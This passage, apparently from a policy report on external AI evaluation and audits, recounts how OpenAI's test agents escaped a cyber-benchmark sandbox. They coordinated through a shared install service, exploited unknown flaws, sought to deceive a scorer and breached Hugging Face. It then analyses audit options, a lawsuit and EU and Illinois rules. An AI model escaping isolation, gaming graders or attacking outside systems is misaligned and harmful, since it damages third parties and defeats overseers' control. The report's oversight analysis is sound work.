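More realistic tests might be harder for models to recognise as tests, but they can also be dangerous, since AISI's test agents have taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

### Doubts about validity and the evaluators' replies

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR it was very difficult to make sure test results meant much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who studies evaluations, said researchers had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. She added that moving from a single model to a larger system, and then to several interacting agents, added more sources of variation each time.

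Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce and chair of an industry group for evaluators, agreed that it was hard to say whether the tests were sufficient at a given time. But he argued that their results were among the best available evidence about model safety. Mallen also thought some findings were meaningful, saying there was now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

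These positions are compatible. Reuel's objection is strongest against a general claim that a system is safe, because that claim covers many situations that no one has tested. It is weaker against the claim that Mythos Preview completed a particular 32-step attack. Mallen's reassurance is harder to assess because it is about what models do not do, so it depends on how well the tests would have caught them doing it.

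In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's time horizons greatly overstate the length of the tasks AI can do in real research, where the work is messier than in a benchmark. He bases this on data from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI. METR's new tasks partly address this objection, and the results on them partly support him. However, Naam is interested in how useful AI is on average, while someone assessing a danger may care more about what it can do in its best few attempts.

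Evaluators also lack time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days to test Astra but got four, according to NPR. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. SecureBio narrowed its assessment because time was short. Better elicitation takes time, so a rushed evaluator is more likely to underestimate a model. A reader who sees only the score would not know why it was low.

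### What changed after the results

The clearest change in a threshold decision came from OpenAI's own tests. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on recent internal evaluations and expert assessments. It later decided that the model met the Critical threshold. According to the system card, OpenAI strengthened the model's isolation and encryption, paused internal work that did not comply with the new safeguards, and monitored external use for misaligned behaviour whenever the model used tools.

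Release decisions that changed because of an outside evaluator are harder to find. Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos Preview when AISI published its results. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI no reason to apply stricter rules. AISI tested Astra before its release on 3 September but published the finding about supply-chain attacks on 28 September. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, but there is no public sign that the results delayed the release.

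Developers can also make different decisions about models with similar scores. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. OpenAI launched it anyway, and the cyber catastrophe that Anthropic's warnings might have suggested did not follow. Its absence is some evidence against the most alarming reading of the scores. It is weaker evidence about the models' underlying ability, because safeguards may have prevented some attacks and others may have gone unnoticed.

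AISI's December results had a more visible effect on advice to possible victims. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences, take old systems offline if they could not secure them, and treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

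## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach and what outside checks could have caught

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cyber abilities when AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, obtained internal credentials and copied four private code repositories.

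### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal service, where agents found they could leave each other messages. They then used previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet, where they found exposed login details for Hugging Face accounts.

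Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

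Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject such answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions.

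OpenAI had several warnings. Agents were leaving each other notes by 12 May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour around that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. The software service crashed on 4 July under the agents' traffic, and responders found that an intruder had administrator-level access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight (UTC), and they broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

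Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible only after a separate alert on 19 July about activity inside its own systems.

### The danger in thorough testing

The harm came from OpenAI's capability test. Removing safeguards, setting hard tasks and allowing a large computing budget make such a test more accurate, but they also made this one more dangerous. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board.

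In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that using the instructions and software from its commercial coding product could cut the agents' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI had to switch off the filters that block hacking because the test would otherwise have measured refusals. But it could perhaps have kept the stronger instructions to stay within bounds without making the test much less accurate.

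Anthropic and Meta also found that their AI systems had hacked into systems they weren't supposed to access, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Moving the tests to an outside evaluator would not remove the danger, since AISI's test agents have also taken unauthorised action against third parties.

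A misconfigured test is a simpler fault than the one at OpenAI. An inspector can find a connection that should have been closed by comparing the setup with the test plan. That kind of comparison would have missed the previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents also used.

### What four outside checks would have examined

Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues assessed whether an outside check could have prevented the breach. Any answer is therefore an inference from the published facts, not a finding. Four kinds of check are worth comparing:

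| Check | What it would have examined | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | How well the models could find and exploit software flaws | OpenAI's capability thresholds |
| Audit against OpenAI's safety framework | Whether staff took the steps that the framework required | The framework's commitments |
| Audit of isolation controls | Whether agents could leave the test environment or contact one another | OpenAI's own design for the environment |
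| Management-system certificate | Whether OpenAI had working processes for managing risks and incidents | ISO/IEC 42001 |

A capability evaluation could have shown OpenAI that its agents were good enough at hacking to threaten the test environment, but not that the environment was weak. OpenAI was already running such an evaluation when the agents escaped.

A propensity test would have been more useful, and METR's June finding about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was a warning. But the research model behind most of the attack was for internal use only, and few OpenAI staff used it, so outside evaluators who see models only shortly before release would never have tested it. OpenAI did not build a test of whether agents attack out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym until after the breach.

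An audit against OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, could have shown whether the company's internal Safety Advisory Group had assessed the research model and whether the required safeguards were in place. But if the framework required strong safeguards only for models intended for customers, OpenAI could have complied with it and still had the breach.

The decision to let the test continue on 27 June would have been hard to audit for a similar reason. The auditor would have needed a rule on when staff must stop a test. OpenAI has since introduced one for the most severe alerts from its new monitoring system. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If a rule like this had covered the June alert, an auditor could have compared the alert with the test's records and reported a violation. Without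 one, the auditor could at most have pointed out that the rule was missing.

An audit of isolation controls had the best chance of finding the fault. OpenAI intended the environment to allow no uncontrolled internet access and no contact between separate agents, and these requirements were specific enough to audit against. An auditor could have seen problems without discovering a new software flaw, because many tests used the same login for the shared service, and the service did not keep its users' activity apart. An auditor who sampled the logs in June might also have found that agents had already reached the internet.

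However, a quick test of the rebuilt service could have been misleading. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on 6 July. Even if the attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success, that chance could have been as high as 63%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose that it launched 20,000 and that each had an independent chance of one in 10,000 of getting out. The chance that at least one succeeded would be:

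> 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 0.86

One agent's success could be enough, because the agents shared what they learned. An auditor should therefore assume that some agent will get past any single barrier, then check whether a second, independent barrier would stop it and how quickly staff would notice. OpenAI now says it is building several independent layers of protection for this reason.

Such an audit would be a compliance audit in form, but much of its evidence would come from attacking the test environment, so the auditors would need skills close to those of the people who run cyber evaluations. They would also lack an agreed outside standard. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that experts at the security firm IANS still see open questions about which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

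A management-system certificate was the least likely of the four to have helped. The certifier's auditors would have looked at how staff reported incidents, which was a real weakness. Staff had seen the message board in May and June, but on 5 and 6 July its existence and importance were still not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. An auditor who followed one of those reports through the company might have noticed the problem.

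But a yearly surveillance audit could easily have come too late, because only 60 days passed between the first message on 12 May and the break-in on 11 July. The research systems might also have been outside the certificate's scope. Even if they were inside it, the certifier would have judged them by OpenAI's own criteria for acceptable risk, and so would have had little basis for saying the company should have stopped the test.

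### Six days inside OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300, and they revised their account considerably. Until the third visit, for example, they had mistaken the name of one of the leading agents for that of a project phase.

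Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too much for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. One analysis agent described an attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face repository without making clear that the code was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but could not rule it out.

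In one of the checks they could make, the investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. This is good evidence that they had most of the records, but not that the AI agents interpreted those records correctly.

OpenAI also controlled the evidence. The investigators could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

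The agreed scope may matter more than any of this. The investigators answered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They did not assess whether the safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI had investigated. The public account of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate an aircraft accident without the airline's invitation. The airline must notify the board immediately. The board can inspect the wreckage, demand records and compel testimony, and it decides what to publish about the cause. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted outsiders to have "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence, by law if AI companies would not grant them voluntarily. METR has called for companies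 to keep systematic logs of such incidents, and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones or at least review the companies' investigations.

The NTSB's approach has drawbacks too. Its investigations often take a year or more, whereas Wijk and colleagues published about six weeks after the attack. By then OpenAI was already changing its safeguards, and a report in late 2027 might have described systems that no longer existed. The board also relies on airlines and manufacturers for technical help, so it is not fully independent of the companies it investigates. But US law bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies risk less by being candid, a protection OpenAI did not have.

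### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, based partly on the company's own disclosures. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If so, a compliance audit against those policies might have caught some of the failures.

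California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading statements and unlawful business practices, and for public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). On the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The incidents the state cites include one in June in which OpenAI's models allegedly accessed non-public data from Australian government websites.

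California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number depends on what counts as losing control, so an auditor would need a definition and the full incident log to verify it. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knows of.

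California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though the court might count misleading statements separately. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

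Before the breach, OpenAI oversaw its testing mainly through internal bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and a board-level Safety and Security Committee. An agreement that Bonta signed when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relies on POLITICO. Outsiders had measured what some of OpenAI's models could do, but OpenAI's account of the breach mentions no earlier outside audit of the test environment. OpenAI brought in METR, Redwood and the security company CrowdStrike after the breach. X could cite an auditor's conclusions in its defence against the European Commission, but OpenAI seems to have had nothing comparable for its isolation controls.

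OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). He also said OpenAI would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. No court had ruled on the allegations when Bonta filed the suit. Similar incidents at other labs may support OpenAI's complaint of unfair treatment, but they are not evidence against the charge that it misled the public about its own testing.

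## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: external evaluation and documentation

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer their models in the European Union, where the AI Act has required developers since August 2025 to assess and reduce the risks of their most advanced models. The Act doesn't require the kind of annual audit that large platforms undergo. Outside scrutiny comes mainly through a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers who sign it keep records for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and have outsiders test some of their models.

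### Articles 53 and 55 and the status of the Code

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Providers must document certain information and give it to authorities or to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), model providers also need a copyright policy and a public summary of the content used for training.

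Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, and that has a significant impact on the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to, for example, public health or security. None of the duties listed in The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) requires an outside evaluator. Providers must evaluate the model, test it adversarially, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and misuse.

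Independent experts wrote the Code to help developers meet these duties until the EU adopts formal standards. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that signs the Code can show compliance with the Act by following the Code, and the Commission focuses on monitoring whether signatories do so. Brundage and colleagues make a stronger claim, that signing gives developers a presumption of conformity with the Act. However, the final text of the safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, states that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

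The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories on 1 August 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A year earlier, Kroet (2025) had reported 26 initial signatories. Many of the signatories probably have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. The chairs who led the drafting of that chapter expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute.

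Meta refused to sign the code, and the list of signatories includes no Chinese developer. Companies that haven't signed still have to comply with the Act, but they can try to show compliance in another way. Since Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, such a company might persuade the AI Office that its own tests are enough.

In the third draft of the Code, released in March 2025 (European Commission, 2025), the drafters dropped the key performance indicators and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. That draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, while the final safety and security chapter has ten. The clause on outside evaluation is in an appendix on how to evaluate models, not among the ten commitments, though it still applies to every signatory with a model that has systemic risk. Dropping the indicators made the Code more flexible, but the indicators could have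 given an auditor specific figures to check.

### When outsiders must test a model

Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment. The signatory's own staff and "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must both test the model. The assessment always covers four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Few outside teams are likely to have the expertise for all four, so a signatory may need several.

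The developer must repeat the assessment if it has reason to believe its case for releasing the model no longer holds. For its most capable models on the market, it must normally do so at least every six months. It can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate, which might include an external evaluator's results.

Between full assessments, the developer can use lighter tests that need not involve outsiders. The Code requires a full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", so a company might never have to show an outside evaluator a model it does not release, such as the OpenAI research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

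### The exemption for similar models

A developer does not need outside evaluators for a "similarly safe or safer model". The comparison is with a reference model that the developer chooses, knows well and has no reason to consider unacceptably risky. The reference model must have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Commission published the Code, so an older model can serve as the reference even if no outsider ever tested it.

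The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question. The developer must not foresee a materially different way for the model to cause harm. The model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. Finally, the developer must know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk, such as new abilities or weaker safeguards.

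The exemption is sensible in principle, because repeating a month of outside tests on a nearly identical model would waste scarce expertise. But the second condition depends on good benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that concern EU regulators. None covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Two models could therefore score the same on all those benchmarks but differ greatly in their ability to escape control, so a developer would need more specialised tests to claim the exemption for loss of control.

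Small increases might also add up. It is unclear whether a model that had no external evaluation can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, ten successive updates of two points each would put the last model 20 points above the one that external evaluators tested.

### The exemption when a search fails

The other exemption is for developers that "fail to appoint" a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying any evaluators they have identified. These developers must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

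Brundage and colleagues think the small number of qualified assessors may limit how often outside evaluation happens. The exemption for developers that find no evaluator also gives them an incentive to offer unattractive terms, which make a failed search more likely. The Code partly guards against this by requiring the developer to offer adequate access, time and resources and to explain the failed search to the AI Office. An auditor could check when the call opened, who applied and why the developer turned them down.

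### Qualifications, independence and access

An evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and proper information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets it is given access to. An independent evaluator must also have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and be free to reach its own conclusions. An ordinary fee is presumably allowed, but the Code doesn't specify what share of an evaluator's income from one developer counts as dependence.

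A year later, the AI Office was still developing independence and qualification requirements for external evaluators. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, it asked experts to help. The Commission has more specific rules for experts it appoints to test models on its behalf. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it must consider any contracts an expert had with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months.

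Under the Code, outside evaluators should get the same kind of support as the developer's own team, including, where appropriate, access to the model's written reasoning, its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power and engineering help to find bugs or refusals that make the model look weaker than it is. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission.

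For most risks and methods, the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for evaluating a model. OpenAI, which has signed the Code, gave SecureBio four days to test GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may still have complied, because the 20 days are an example and it may have relied on other evaluators for biology. But the AI Office would have good reason to ask how four days could be adequate.

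After release, signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The Code sets no such limit on delays for evaluators who test a model before release. Those evaluators should keep control over publication, but existing confidentiality agreements still apply, so the Code might allow an arrangement like METR's, in which OpenAI had to approve the report.

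### The documents and who can see them

| Document | Contents | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | How the developer assesses risks, which risks it accepts and who is responsible | The AI Office, in full; the public may get a summary |
| Model Report | Why the developer considers a model's risks acceptable, with evidence | The AI Office, almost always in full; the public may get a summary |
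| Model Documentation Form | Information about any general-purpose model that Article 53 requires | Authorities or downstream providers |
| Supporting records | The model's architecture, detailed test results, safeguards and key decisions | The AI Office, on request |

The Framework is a safety framework whose contents the Code prescribes. For each of the four main risks, the developer must define measurable risk levels based on the model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. The developer chooses the levels itself, so it has an interest in setting them high.

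The Model Report is the most useful document for judging a particular release. It contains a detailed justification for accepting the risks, much like a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). It also states the conditions under which that justification would fail, which should help readers notice when the report is out of date.

In its report on the model, the developer must include any available reports from outside evaluators. It must also explain why it chose those evaluators, what access they had and how their findings affected its decision. If no outsider tested the model, the developer must explain which exemption applied. The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it may accept an interim report first and the rest up to 15 business days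 later.

For each relevant evaluation, the developer must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples can reveal a common fault but easily miss a less common one. If the model refused half of the questions, as in Larkfield's original test, the chance that at least one refusal appears among five samples is:

> 1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97

If the model cheated in 14% of the runs, five samples would contain no cheating about 47% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it may see no reason to if the first five look normal.

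Developers must publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. Customers and researchers therefore see much less than the AI Office does. A public document such as OpenAI's system card for Astra may contain much of what is in the full Model Report, but readers can't tell what it leaves out.

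The developer must keep most technical records for at least ten years after release and records of serious incidents for at least five. These records could let an investigator reconstruct a decision long after the model is obsolete.

### Using the documents for an audit

The Code already requires something close to an internal compliance audit. At least once a year, a signatory must assess whether its Framework is adequate and record any times it failed to follow the Framework. Someone must also give the board assurance about the company's risk management, with help from outside auditors "as appropriate". A developer could therefore hire an outside auditor for this work, but does not have to.

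Some of the Code's provisions would be good audit criteria. An auditor could compare a model's release date with the date on which the AI Office received the Model Report, or count the days that an evaluator had access. An auditor could also check whether incident reports met their deadlines. For example, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI learned that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face breach only after an alert on 19 July, so under this rule its report would have been due around 25 July.

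Other provisions are more complete but harder to audit. Larkfield's original promise failed because it did not specify how hard to test the model. The Code requires "state-of-the-art" elicitation that at least matches what relevant attackers could achieve, so Larkfield could not count refusals as evidence of inability. But two auditors might disagree about what attackers could achieve or which methods were state of the art. The outside evaluator's report would help settle this by showing how much more capability another team could elicit from the model.

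Outsiders have used the Code's clauses as a standard even without an audit. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared them with the external testing of models from eight companies, including Meta and three Chinese developers that had not signed the Code.

The Code would give an auditor less basis for assessing isolation, the weak point in the Hugging Face breach. Its closest provision is for a security review, which focuses on protecting models from theft and unauthorised access, including by the models themselves, rather than on protecting other companies from agents under test. Signatories also need an independent security review only if their own expertise is inadequate, which a frontier developer is unlikely to admit.

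Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to hire an auditor every year, even if its service hasn't changed. The auditor must try to reach a conclusion on every duty, and the platform must publish the auditor's report. Under the Code, by contrast, most outside work happens when a model is new or has changed. The evaluators test particular risks, and the AI Office judges whether the company complied with the law. This division suits each party's skills better, but the public gets no regular opinion on the developer's conduct.

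### A new flagship and a minor update

Suppose Larkfield has signed the Code and plans to release a much more capable flagship model in September. Its previous model cannot serve as a reference because the new one scores far higher on biology and cyber tests and can work alone for much longer. Larkfield therefore needs outside evaluators for all four main risks.

Larkfield opens a four-week public call for outside evaluators on 1 June. Qualified teams apply to test the model for risks in biology, cyber attacks and manipulation, and Larkfield gives them 20 business days from mid-July with a version that does not refuse requests. The biology team finds that the model outperforms most virologists, so Larkfield adds stronger safeguards and tests whether they withstand attack. No qualified team applies to test for loss of control, so Larkfield's staff do those tests alone, and Larkfield treats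 any score within ten points of its danger threshold as having crossed it.

The AI Office receives a Model Report with the three evaluators' reports and an explanation of the failed search. After release, Larkfield also has to give a number of independent evaluators free access to the model.

In November, Larkfield releases an update that costs less to run and formats its answers better. The update scores no higher than the flagship on relevant tests, has no new tools and keeps the same safeguards. Larkfield can treat it as similarly safe and release it without outside evaluation. If it counts the update as a new model, it has to give the AI Office its reasons in a Model Report, but it doesn't have to publish a summary or offer outside evaluators free access.

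The comparison needs more data than Larkfield might expect. Suppose both models score about 40% on separate random samples of 120 questions. The 95% margin of error on the difference is:

> 1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.12, or about 12 percentage points

So the update could be noticeably better at biology without the test showing it. To reduce the margin of error to two points, Larkfield would need about 4,600 questions per model, or fewer if it gave both models the same questions. The Code requires developers to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover such errors, so a small test would be a weak basis for the exemption.

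In December, Larkfield leaves the model unchanged but gives it new hacking tools and ten times the computing budget per task. The Code gives extra tools and computing power as examples of changes that can undermine the original justification, though customers might consider this a smaller change than the November update. If the change is material, Larkfield has to finish a new full assessment first, with outside evaluators for any risk on which the model no longer counts as similarly safe. AISI's cyber tests support this rule, since the same model got further with a larger computing budget.

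### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models, require developers to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and fine developers up to 3% of global annual turnover. The AI Office nonetheless describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The Office had held such discussions during the previous year.

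The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

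In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the Commission had sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20. The safety questions covered independent external evaluations, security and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Virkkunen said that the Commission had also sent the companies guidance on carrying out external evaluations, because advanced models had become harder to assess and evaluators needed expertise and enough time.

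OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). A developer that refused to sign the Code can therefore still face questions about its tests.

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic the requests about their agents' attacks on outside organisations after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the harm occurred during internal tests, while many of the Act's duties depend on a model's release.

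If a developer's answers are inadequate, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can demand the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't watch the tests. The investigators from METR and Redwood who spent six days at OpenAI had no comparable powers.

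The Commission still needs people and facilities to use this access well. In September it was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser and can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Because the Commission's tests will use the most capable models with few safeguards, its environments will need better isolation than the one OpenAI's agents escaped from in July.

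## Illinois's annual audits of frontier developers

From 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of a developer's risk management, which the EU's Code of Practice leaves optional. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Legislators modelled it largely on laws in California and New York, which require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports. The original bills for both laws also required audits.

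### The audit clauses that California and New York dropped

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. An earlier version would also have required independent audits from 2030. According to the Assembly's analysis of the bill (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025), by September 2025 legislators had removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The bill set no specific standards for what developers disclosed. Business groups still objected that $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. Anthropic supported the bill, saying it would formalise what it and many other developers already did. The governor approved the final text (California Legislature,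 *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) on 29 September.

As introduced by Assemblymember Alex Bores, New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire outside auditors to verify their compliance. Legislators removed that requirement before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated further changes, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul had much of the text replaced with text from California's law. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The changes also removed a ban on releasing models that the developer considered unreasonably dangerous.

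New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section on audits. It does give the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The department can consider additional reporting requirements, but it is unclear whether it could require audits on its own authority.

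New York legislators have since tried to restore outside checks. A 2026 State Senate bill would give "third party verifiers" access to developers' unredacted documents and forbid developers from making the verifiers' payment depend on the result.

### Which developers and risks the Illinois law covers

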